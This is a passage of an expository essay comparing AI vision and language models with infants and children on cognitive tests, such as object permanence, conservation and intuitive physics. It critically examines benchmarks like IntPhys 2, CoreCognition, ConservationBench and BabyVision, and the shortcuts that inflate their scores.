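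Mitchell also recommends new variations on familiar problems, because a model's training data may have included the originals or similar ones. She and Martha Lewis tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then changed the alphabet used in the puzzles, reordering some letters or replacing letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse.

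A model can get the right answer to a new problem for the wrong reason. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini puzzles that require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and asked them to state the rule in words. Each puzzle was based on a simple concept such as inside and outside. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules relied on the numbers that represented colours in the text version of the puzzle, which had nothing to do with the concept. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the stated rules nearly always fitted the grids that the models produced. When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of text, a model sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because it had misjudged the grid's size.

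Failures can be more informative than successes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how psychologists use patterns of error and judgements of similarity to infer mental representations they can't observe directly. In one of its examples, GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. People who can count don't find 29 that much harder than 30. GPT-4 probably did better on 30 because that number is more common in text, and it learned by predicting text.

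A more recent study by Jia, Geng and colleagues, *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), breaks counting down further by letting nine vision-language models put numbered tags on the objects in a picture, much as a child points at each one while counting. The tags show whether a model skipped an object, tagged one twice or tagged empty space. In a picture of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags correctly, missed one apple and answered "24", a mistake that a person who knows how to count could make through inattention. Claude Sonnet 5's answer matched the number of tags it had placed only about half the time. Yet it counted 72% of the dot pictures correctly when it gave only a number, so it must usually have reached its answers in some other way.

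Children who understand counting know that the order in which they count objects doesn't change the total. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer far more often when the order was reversed than when the count was repeated in the same order, whereas reversing the order barely affected Gemini 3.7 Flash. Jia and colleagues conclude that counting is not a single ability in models.

### LEVANTE-bench

Most comparisons of models with children look only at how many questions each gets right. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, a project that includes Frank, made the comparison at three levels. They used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada, and tested 22 vision-language models, among them GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. There were six multiple-choice tasks:

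- mathematics
- vocabulary
- sentence understanding
- matrix reasoning, which means choosing the picture that completes a pattern
- theory of mind, with questions about what the people in a story believe or feel
- mental rotation, which means choosing the picture that shows a shape turned round rather than mirrored.

At the broadest level, Tan and colleagues asked whether the tasks that were hard for children were also hard for models. Within each task, they then compared individual questions. Children had not all seen the same questions, so the researchers could not just count correct answers. In the basic form of their statistical model, a child with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

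P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Fitting this relationship to all the answers gives a difficulty for every question, even though different children answered different questions.

At the finest level they compared wrong answers. If dᵢ is the share of children who chose option i, and mᵢ is the share of a model's runs that did, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

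D(d ‖ m) = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ / mᵢ)

Suppose a vocabulary question asks for the bucket and shows four pictures. One measure compares the share of children who choose each picture with the share of the model's answers that go to it. The measure is zero if the shares are identical, and it becomes large if children often choose a picture that the model rarely chooses.

| Who answers | Bucket | Basket | Spade | Hat | Divergence from the children |
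|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Model A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Model B, which guesses | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.42 |
| Model C, which is always right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.1 |

Model A is right exactly as often as the children, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it confuses the bucket with a hat where they confuse it with a basket. Model C's figure is so high because it never chooses an option that some children choose. This would make the formula divide by zero, so Tan and colleagues add a tiny number, 10⁻¹², to each share, and the option then adds a lot to the total. The guesser is the closest of the three to these children by this measure. Tan and colleagues compared each model with children of one ability level at a time, so an accurate model could still come close to the most able children.

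More capable models matched children more closely on which tasks were hard, but even the best model matched the children less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. On individual questions, the agreement was mostly positive but weak. Compared with models, children did relatively better at addition and worse at fractions. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. Models did better with solid shapes, though every model scored close to chance on mental rotation.

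In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the larger models' answers were closest to those of more able children, and the smallest models' answers to those of less able children, who were often younger. Some of the resemblance could come from guessing rather than from small models thinking like young children, since a young child and a weak model will both spread their answers over the wrong options. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

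The gap between competence and performance appeared here too. One of the smallest models, Qwen 0.8B, scored anywhere from 28% to 57% in mathematics depending on the wording of the prompt, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. But on mental rotation, none of the smaller models that Tan and colleagues tested reliably beat chance with any prompt or after extra training on spatial problems. As with Nim, the failure persisted despite attempts to remove the obstacles. Special-purpose networks can do the task, so the failure isn't a limit of computer vision in general.

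### Which kind of sharing would reduce ontology mismatch?

LEVANTE-bench measures shared verdicts and errors, and its designers want models that resemble children because they hope to learn about children. Someone who asks an AI whether the diamond is still in the vault needs a correct answer even when a person watching the camera would be fooled. A human simulator, which answers as that person would, agrees with people on all the ordinary cases but also reproduces their mistakes, so a close match in errors could be a bad sign.

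Shared similarity relations might help a researcher find the part of a model that corresponds to "diamond", but two systems can group objects in the same way and still make different predictions about them. An internal state that plays the same role in prediction and action as the human concept seems closest to what researchers seek in ontology identification. It is also the hardest to test for, especially in commercial models whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. It therefore matters whether the easier tests predict the result of this one, for example whether a model that rejects the bottomless bucket, or groups the flask with the lunchbox, usually also has an internal state that tracks the toy into the kitchen.

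## Measuring surprise in infants and in video models

Psychologists measure how long a baby looks at a scene because they can't check whether she has an internal state that stands for a hidden object. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) used looking time to challenge Piaget's claim that object permanence begins at about nine months.

They also wanted to rule out a simpler explanation that earlier work had left open. T. G. R. Bower had found that seven-week-olds responded differently to an object that gradually went behind something and to one that dissolved or imploded. But babies often see things go behind other things and rarely, if ever, see anything implode, so Bower's babies may just have noticed an unfamiliar kind of disappearance.

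### The drawbridge experiment

The experiment used a wooden screen hinged to the floor so that it could swing up and away from the baby like a drawbridge. Twenty-one babies, about five and a half months old on average, watched it from a parent's lap. The parents wore glasses that blocked their view, so they could not cue the babies as Clever Hans's questioners had cued the horse.

1. *Habituation.* The baby watched the screen swing through a half circle (180 degrees) and back, over and over, with nothing behind it, until she lost interest.
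2. *The box.* An experimenter put a bright yellow box with red stars behind the screen. The baby could see the box while the screen lay flat, but the screen hid it as it rose.
3. *The possible event.* The screen rose 120 degrees, reached the box, stopped and came back.
4. *The impossible event.* The screen rose 120 degrees and then kept going to 180, as though the box had gone. When it swung back, the box was standing where it had been.

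The experimenters staged the impossible event with a one-way mirror. When the screen reached the box, they switched the lights so that the baby saw the reflection of a second chamber, identical except that it had no box, where another experimenter finished the swing. The switch looked like a brief flicker to an adult. The experimenters used the same switch during habituation, so the flicker was already familiar to the babies at the test.

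The design works because two hypotheses about the baby make opposite predictions. If she thinks the box is still there and that the screen can't pass through it, she should look longer at the impossible event. If the box stops existing for her once it is out of sight, she should look longer at the possible event, because it contains a new, shorter movement, while the impossible event repeats the full swing that has already bored her. The babies looked reliably longer at the impossible event.

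To check whether babies just find a full swing more fun to watch than a short one, Baillargeon and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the box to one side of the screen's path, so that neither swing was impossible. The preference for the full swing went away. They concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object continues to exist in the same place and that one solid object can't move through another. The experiment can't test these separately, because a baby who lacked either piece of knowledge would have no reason to find the full swing odd. Baillargeon then used a similar procedure with younger babies in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (1987).

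### What a longer look can mean

Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) give the standard reading of such results in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*. If infants look reliably longer at the unexpected event, and the controls are appropriate, researchers infer that the infants have the expectation being tested. Critics doubt that the controls are ever good enough. The psychologist Marshall Haith objected in 1998 that a baby may look longer because a scene is perceptually new, without having worked out that anything impossible has happened. Paulus (2022) argues that a method is a kind of hypothesis that evidence can count against, and that psychologists should stop using this method.

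Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, revisited the drawbridge experiment. They habituated each of 36 babies to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a short swing up to a block, or a full swing apparently through a block. Every baby then saw all three events, plus a short swing with no block. This let them separate the effect of impossibility from that of what each baby had already watched. They concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined the looking times. Familiarity matters because babies sometimes prefer a familiar sight, especially if they haven't yet had enough of it, and the impossible event in the 1985 experiment repeated the familiar full swing.

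I don't think this invalidates the original study, because a preference for the familiar swing should also have appeared when the box stood to one side.

But it does show that what a baby has recently seen can drive her looking, and one set of controls can't rule out every such effect.

The method also has defenders. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reviewed the evidence for it and consider it an important tool, which researchers have used in thousands of studies. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, reply to the critics at length and point out that researchers now record other behaviour and brain activity as well as looking. Both sides may be partly right. Infants look longer at things that are merely new and also at events that adults find surprising. The two effects seem to be independent, since how a baby habituates predicts only the first and her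 age predicts only the second.

### From looking time to prediction error

For a video predictor, researchers use prediction error in place of looking time and call it "surprise". With E, P and Ē standing for the encoder, the predictor and the trailing copy of the encoder, as before, the surprise is

S = d( P(E(past frames)), Ē(future frames) )

where d is a distance, such as the average absolute difference between the two lists of numbers. The program repeats this in overlapping windows along the video and averages the results. A pair counts as correct if the impossible video has the larger average, so guessing gives 50%.

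The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so it can't habituate as an infant does. Researchers have to guard against false positives through their choice of videos. IntPhys, a test made of simple computer-generated scenes, and its successor IntPhys 2 both use sets of four videos, in which each outcome is possible in one context and impossible in the other. In an example from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. The errors below are invented.

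| Scene | What the ball does | Possible? | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick on the path | Hits the brick and changes course | Yes | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Brick on the path | Rolls straight on | No | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Clear path | Changes course for no reason | No | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Clear path | Rolls straight on | Yes | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Model A has a larger error whenever the ball changes course, presumably because a turn is harder to predict than a straight line. It gets the clear-path pair right (0.44 against 0.28) and the brick pair wrong (0.30 against 0.42), so it scores 50%. It would have scored 100% on a test with only clear paths. Model B's error depends on whether the brick is there, and it gets both pairs right. Any model whose error depends only on what the ball does will get exactly one of the two pairs right.

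### V-JEPA on the first tests

In early 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, two similar tests. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did barely better than untrained networks. Untrained networks are a useful baseline because they sometimes beat chance. For example, they scored 58% on GRASP's videos about support, which must come from a superficial difference between the videos.

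Scores also varied by principle. A smaller V-JEPA trained on tutorial videos scored 86% on object permanence in IntPhys, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On solidity and collisions, it did not reliably beat untrained networks. A baby needs both permanence and solidity to find the drawbridge odd, and this model showed evidence only of permanence. Garrido and his colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker results: the model receives few frames per second, its memory covers only three or four seconds of video, and collisions may be rare in its training data.

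To find out how much video the model needed, the researchers cut the training set to 128 hours of unique video, or roughly a week. Accuracy stayed above 70% on every property they considered, but the training program had replayed those hours until the model had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of video also mattered, since a model trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored close to chance.

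These are also best-case scores, because for each model and property the researchers used whichever length of opening gave the highest accuracy. Doing this for every model keeps the comparison between models fair, but a baby gets only one version of the experiment.

### IntPhys 2

IntPhys had become too easy, so several of the same researchers at Meta built a harder test, IntPhys 2. It has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting and shadows. In every scene, something goes out of view, either behind an object or because the camera turns away. The videos test permanence, solidity, continuity and *immutability*, meaning that objects keep their shape and structure. Meta's leaderboard covers 344 of these videos, and Meta keeps their correct answers private so that developers can't train on them.

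| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |

The comparison favored the models. People rated the plausibility of one video at a time, after watching ten examples in which nothing impossible happened, while the video predictors could compare both videos in a pair. When Bordes and colleagues also tested the predictors on single videos, their performance stayed near chance. The main-set figures for models are also the best from a range of settings, usually about a dozen.

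Bordes and his colleagues suspect that V-JEPA fell from 98.3% to 53.8% because of its limited memory, as objects stay out of view for longer in the new videos. V-JEPA processes 16 frames at a time, so a researcher has to choose between frames close enough together to show smooth motion and frames far enough apart to include the moment the object was last visible. Memory may not be the whole explanation. Camera movement is one of the main novelties of IntPhys 2, but it doesn't seem to account for the low scores, because the models were close to chance even when the camera stood still.

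Newer open vision-language models have not closed the gap. In *PhysMRV* (July 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues asked four of them whether each video in the main set was possible. Qwen3-VL, Cosmos-Reason2 and InternVL3.5 scored 50%, and LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 48% because it called almost everything plausible. Giving the models written physical rules and descriptions of similar events raised the best score to about 54%. We can't infer from these results how the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would do.

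A model can score low here even if it has the right expectation, because it must also detect that the video violates it. In *From Priors to Perception*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o a video in which dominoes fall although the ball never touches them. The model's answer described a transfer of energy from the ball, applying a correct expectation about dominoes to a collision that didn't happen. On matched pairs of such videos, GPT-4o judged both videos correctly 31% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33%, compared with 25% for independent coin flips. Both models are now old, but the distinction between lacking an expectation and failing to detect a violation applies to any model that answers in words.

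*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score on IntPhys 2. They used networks that process one still image at a time, and measured how unevenly the embedding changes from frame to frame. Choosing the more uneven video of each pair scored 58.8% to 61.7%, depending on the network. Combining four networks raised the score to 93.3%, close to the human score.

The combined score of 93.3% is suspiciously high. If four networks were each right on 60% of pairs and made independent mistakes, at least one would be right on 97% of pairs. So 93.3% is about what we would expect if a pair counted as solved whenever any network got it right, a method that requires knowing the answers. Internò and colleagues describe a different rule, which uses the most confident network's answer, but it is hard to see how confidence alone could raise the score that much.

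Individual networks with no memory of earlier frames slightly outscored V-JEPA 2, so a score of about 60% on this test doesn't require object permanence. In people, a brain signal that tracks the number of objects in mind stays high while the objects are behind a screen, but the corresponding measure in one of these networks fell to nearly zero.

### Training on a child's view

One possible remedy is to train on the kind of video that children see. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on head-camera recordings, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In their tests, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%. The model that Garrido's group had trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and a pixel predictor trained on the head-camera recordings scored 53%. These scores are all too close to chance to show whether video from a child's view is better or worse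 training material than video from the internet.

Su and colleagues also plotted the error frame by frame for two pairs of videos. The curves for the possible and impossible versions had very similar shapes, whether or not the models had classified the pair correctly. A little noise in the average error could therefore determine which video counted as more surprising.

### Impossible physics or unusual motion?

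An objection similar to Haith's about infants applies to video models. An object that teleports breaks the principle of continuity, but it also changes the picture suddenly in a way that is rare in natural video. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a small world model had a higher error when objects jumped to random places than when the same scenes ran normally. This could be because the model predicts that objects will persist or because it predicts that pictures will change gradually.

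In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by flipping videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, turning them upside down, and playing them backwards. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion. A left-right flip keeps the physics possible, but the other two changes make it implausible when the video involves gravity or momentum. A model that has learned physics should therefore have a higher error for upside-down and reversed videos, but not for mirrored ones.

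On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones. On IntPhys, it rose only for mirrored videos. No physical principle distinguishes left from right in these scenes, so the IntPhys result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the error measures physical implausibility. The GRASP result also has another possible explanation, since upside-down rooms are rare in training videos. Hu and colleagues presented this work as a conference poster and are still extending the tests to people and other models.

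In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) found that a V-JEPA 2 model behaves like model A in the invented example. They made videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is normal above the platform and impossible above the gap, and the opposite is true of falling further. The model saw the first 12 of 48 frames, which were the same for both endings in each setting.

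Across 256 versions of the scene, the average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. The impossible ending therefore produced a larger error than the possible one above the gap, but a smaller error above the platform. Testing only the gap would have wrongly suggested that the model understood support.

A robot that used surprise as an alarm would have no matching video to compare with, so it would need a fixed cut-off. Hristov and colleagues set one using separate scenes and applied it to new ones. It was right 54% of the time overall, 81% above the gap and 27% above the platform. It raised a false alarm on about 69% of the physically possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally on the platform.

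Other changes affected the error without breaking any physical law. In a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error, while replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised it, even though a still picture is easy to predict. Yet the embeddings may contain some physical information that the error doesn't reflect. Hristov's group trained a linear probe on the larger model's embeddings of IntPhys 2 videos. In new scenes, the probe distinguished possible from impossible events with 58% accuracy, compared with 49% for a probe on VideoMAEv2.

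## Question batteries and the controls that expose shortcuts

Researchers can interpret a video predictor's error only by comparing it with the error on a matched clip. A vision-language model seems easier to test because it can answer questions. In a typical item, the model receives a few frames from a video, in order, followed by a multiple-choice question. For example, the first frame might show two rows of five coins, the middle frames a hand spreading out the upper row, and the last frame the result. The model then has to choose whether the upper row has more coins in the last frame, the lower row has more, or the two rows have the same number.

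"The same" is correct, but a model could choose it without understanding anything about coins. This task is one of Piaget's most famous, so the model might have learned the answer from its training data. It might say "the same" whenever someone asks whether two things are the same. Or it might guess, and be right one time in three. A *shortcut* is a cue or habit that produces right answers on a test without the concept the test is meant to measure.

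Marking also takes care, because models often reply with a paragraph instead of a letter. Li and colleagues had a program look for standard phrasings. If it found none, it asked four language models which option the reply had chosen, and accepted an answer if at least three agreed. About 6.5% of replies still could not be matched to an option, but more than half would have gone unmatched if the researchers had accepted only replies identical to one of the options. They also showed each question several times with the options in a different order, since some models favour a particular position.

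### CoreCognition

Li and colleagues presented the CoreCognition test at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It has 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, and the researchers tested 230 models on them with 11 different prompts. In one kind of permanence question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. In perspective-taking questions, the model has to say how things look from someone else's position. Each ability belongs to one of three of Piaget's stages of development, which the table calls early, middle and late. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024.

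| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Early | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Continuity | Early | 78.9% | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| Spatial layout | Early | 75.6% | 68.0% | 61.2% |
| Constancy of size, shape and colour | Early | 90.7% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Boundaries of objects | Early | 85.7% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Perspective-taking | Middle | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
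| Conservation of quantity | Middle | 88.9% | 70.0% | 78.4% |
| Classes and subclasses | Middle | 71.9% | 57.5% | 75.5% |
| Mechanical reasoning | Late | 87.7% | 77.5% | 85.1% |
| Understanding intentions | Late | 82.0% | 85.2% | 87.5% |
| Tool use | Late | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |

Overall, people averaged 87.0% on the test, GPT-4o 69.3% and o1 74.9%. The paper's text reports wider gaps than its table supports. Li and colleagues conclude that models do well at what children learn late but badly at what they learn early, and that models therefore lack the core knowledge that people build everything else on.

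The order in the table is less tidy than that. GPT-4o did about as well as people at finding where one object ends and another begins, which is an early ability, and its worst score was in the middle stage. The late group also includes understanding intentions, although infants attribute goals in their first year. In their appendix, Li and colleagues put a full understanding of intentions at about age 12. That may be right for complicated intentions, but it is strangely late for their own example, realising that someone reaching for a cup wants a drink. If we move intentions to the early group, GPT-4o's average there rises only from 70.5% to 73.0%, still well below its scores for tool use and mechanical reasoning. The contrast therefore remains, but one of the things models do best is then an early ability.

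The perspective-taking scores also show an odd pattern. Of the 30 models that Li and colleagues list individually, 23 did better at intentions than at perspective-taking, mostly by a wide margin, and the other seven show the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 28.9% on perspective-taking and 80.5% on intentions, while QVQ-72B-Preview, from the same developer, scored 83.3% and 30.7%. This could be a real difference between the models, but the same pattern would appear if somebody had swapped the two columns for seven of them, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the perspective-taking scores alone.

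The low score for permanence needs a different kind of caution, because Li and colleagues deliberately made their questions harder than the tasks psychologists use with young children. In the drawbridge experiment, babies had to remember only one box in one place. A model that picks the wrong cup has lost track of the ball, which is different from treating it as if it no longer exists. People lose track too. They got 12% of these questions wrong, and nobody doubts that they have object permanence.

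Bigger models were not much better at the early abilities. For each ability, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' accuracy against their size. Accuracy rose significantly less with size in seven of the nine early and middle abilities than in the late ones, and in perspective-taking it fell. Models trained to reason at length before answering had no clear advantage over similar models without that training.

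Most changes to the prompt, such as promising the model a $200 tip or asking it to think step by step, made little difference. The exception was starting the prompt with a short description of the concept, which raised accuracy by over 6%. This suggests that the models had some competence that their performance on the other prompts didn't show. Li and colleagues think the description may act as a cue that helps a model retrieve knowledge scattered across its network. A simpler explanation is that the description gives away the answer. If a prompt explains that objects do not stop existing when nobody can see them, a model can work out the expected answer without using the video.

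### Concept hacking

Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts directly with a method they call *concept hacking*. They altered the picture in each of 45 items so that the same question had the opposite answer, but left irrelevant details unchanged. One original picture shows a bridge running out to sea, which looks narrower in the distance but has a constant width. In the altered picture, the bridge actually tapers.

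A model can respond to such a pair in four ways. If it gets both pictures right, it may have the concept. If it gets only the original right, it has probably learned a stock answer about distant things looking smaller. GPT-4o gave this answer for the tapering bridge, explaining that the converging lines created an illusion. If a model gets only the altered picture right, it may believe that bridges shrink as they go out to sea, so Li and colleagues count it as lacking the concept. They also count a model that gets both wrong as lacking it.

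Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered pictures. A model that merely couldn't see the picture would score near chance, so when a model scores below chance, something must be steering it toward the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that growing models get better at shortcuts rather than closer to the concept. They also report that many of the models relying on shortcuts were small and weak, and that susceptibility to shortcuts had no simple relationship to size. The test has only 45 pairs for 12 abilities, fewer than four per ability, and random guessing on two-option questions gets both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time. The method can show that a model often uses shortcuts,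 but with so few pairs it can't show which concepts the model lacks.

### ConservationBench

Several of the same researchers then built ConservationBench, a test in which every item has a control (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*). It tests *conservation*, Piaget's term for the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In 192 videos, an experimenter spreads out a row of coins, moves a straw, pours a liquid into a glass of a different shape or squashes a ball of playdough. In the 192 control videos, the same things happen but the quantity changes, because she adds a coin, changes the length of an extendable straw, leaves some liquid in the first glass or keeps some playdough in her hand.

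Each question has three options, as in the coin example. A model that always answers "the same" gets every conserving item right and every control wrong, so it averages 50%. Random guessing averages 33.3%. Always answering "the same" therefore looks clearly better than guessing, even though a model can do it without using the video. Of the 112 models that Luo and colleagues tested, only 19 averaged more than 50%.

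A stricter way to score the test is to give credit for a pair only if the model gets both items right. The model that always says "the same" then scores 0%. The guesser scores 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. More generally, suppose a model ignores the video, says "the same" with probability s, and otherwise picks one of the other two options with equal probability. Then

- its accuracy on conserving items is s
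- its accuracy on controls is (1 − s)/2
- its average is (1 + s)/4
- its score on pairs is s(1 − s)/2.

The average keeps rising as s increases to 1, but the score on pairs peaks at 12.5%, when s is one half.

| | Conserving items | Controls | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 49.4% | 1.6% |
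| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 63.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 60.4% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 69.1% | 41.2% |
| Six people | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 96.7% |

InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, comes close to the hypothetical model that always answers "the same", and it ranked 20th out of 112 by average score. A version of LLaVA 1.6 scored about 33% on both kinds of item but 0% on pairs. Random guessing would have got some pairs right, but always choosing the same letter would have got none if both items of a pair listed their options in the same order.

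Across all 112 models, accuracy on conserving items correlated at −0.51 with accuracy on controls, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. We would expect roughly this if the models differed mainly in how readily they say "the same". If that were the only difference, the correlation would be −1.

On pairs, 82 of the models scored below 10%. Luo and colleagues say that only three exceeded chance, but they use a chance level of 33.3%, which is correct for a single item and too high for a pair. Chance for a pair is 11.1%, and 27 models exceeded it. The best of them clearly use the video. A model that ignored it and answered "the same" as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on conserving items would get about 3% of the controls right. Gemini got 43.9% right, so it detected many of the changes but missed more than half.

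To find out why the models tended to answer "the same", Luo and colleagues replaced all the frames with blank white images and repeated the questions with 62 of the models. The models then answered "the same" more than 70% of the time, regardless of the original item. With the real frames, they gave that answer on only about 60% of the conserving items, where it was correct, so they would have scored higher on those items with blank images. They also answered "the same" nearly as often when given the question with no image, which suggests they were not just describing two identical blank spaces.

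In ConservationBench, Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of explaining the concept in the prompt, by putting a definition of conservation before each question for 12 of the models. On the coin videos, these models then got 86% of the conserving items right and 1.4% of the controls. Their scores were about as uneven without the definition, so it didn't help them notice when a quantity had changed. This shows why a gain like the one in CoreCognition is hard to interpret without controls, though it doesn't prove that the gain came from giving the answer away, because CoreCognition covers other concepts.

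### Seeing the change or understanding it

Getting both items of a pair right still doesn't prove that a model understands conservation. In the coin task, it could ignore the transformation and count the coins in the last frame, and in the straw task it could compare the lengths visible at the end. Luo and colleagues distinguish these tasks from the liquid and playdough tasks, where a person has to watch the transformation. The height of the liquid in the new glass, for example, doesn't show whether some was left behind. A good score on liquid and playdough would therefore be better evidence for the concept than a good score on coins.

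A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because a model might not notice the water left in the first glass, just as GPT-4o missed the gap between the ball and the dominoes. Luo and colleagues tried to make the change easier to notice by increasing the number of frames from 3 to as many as 16, and by having people choose the most informative ones. Adding frames did not consistently improve results, and on the liquid and playdough tasks the models did worse with the frames people chose than with evenly spaced ones. They also did worse on the coin and straw tasks when they were first asked to describe what happened.

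In another experiment, 12 models received a written description of each video, either with the frames or instead of them. They still favoured "the same" for coins and straws, but the preference reversed for liquid and playdough. With the description alone, they got only 1.4% of the conserving liquid items and 4.4% of the conserving playdough items right. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem lies in reasoning about the physical world as well as in vision. The evidence is weaker than it looks because another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the descriptions. If it overlooked the leftover water, the 12 models could not have recovered that detail from the text. The reversal still matters, because a model with a concept of conservation should apply it whether the pouring is shown or described.

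The effect of size is more encouraging than Luo and colleagues suggest. Larger models did better on controls, with size accounting for about 24% of the variation, but no better or worse on conserving items. The paper describes this as a growing bias towards saying that something changed, but such a bias should have lowered accuracy on conserving items. It seems more likely that larger models detect a little more of what happens in the video.

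### BabyVision and its rising scores

The newest models in ConservationBench date from 2025, and scores on tests like this can change within months. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It has 388 questions that require close looking but little knowledge or language. Some ask which piece fits a gap, how many blocks are in a stack, or where a line leads after crossing several others. Most are not multiple choice, so guessing helps less.

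In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children at one school. On these, Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with children is rough because it used so few questions.

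Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has since reached 68.5%, according to LLM Stats, a website that collects test results. The gap between the best model and adults has shrunk from 44 points to 26. A claim based on the January score that such models can't see what a small child sees would have needed revision within the year.

The models may since have learned to see better, or their developers may have trained them on puzzles of this type. Chen and colleagues tried such training in a small experiment. They collected another 1,400 puzzles in the same way as the test questions and used them to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The model got steadily better at the training puzzles and at similar ones it hadn't seen. Its score on BabyVision itself rose from 13.1% to 17.9%.

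The gains were uneven. Its accuracy at completing flat patterns nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its accuracy at following a line to the end fell from 12.3% to 3.5%, and its average across all the tracking questions fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, which is little use for following a line. In one puzzle, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person would run a finger along each line, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview described the cup's route in words, went onto the wrong line at a crossing, and so swapped two of the bins. Having a model draw its answer hasn't solved the problem so far, as none of the three image generators that Chen and colleagues tested traced a correct route through any maze.

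So practice on the format can raise a score without improving every ability the test covers. That doesn't show that practice explains the rise to 68.5%. It added less than five points in the experiment, although a large developer might gain more with a bigger model and far more puzzles. Separate scores for each question type would help, because a model that had improved as much at following lines as at completing patterns would be more likely to have learned to see.

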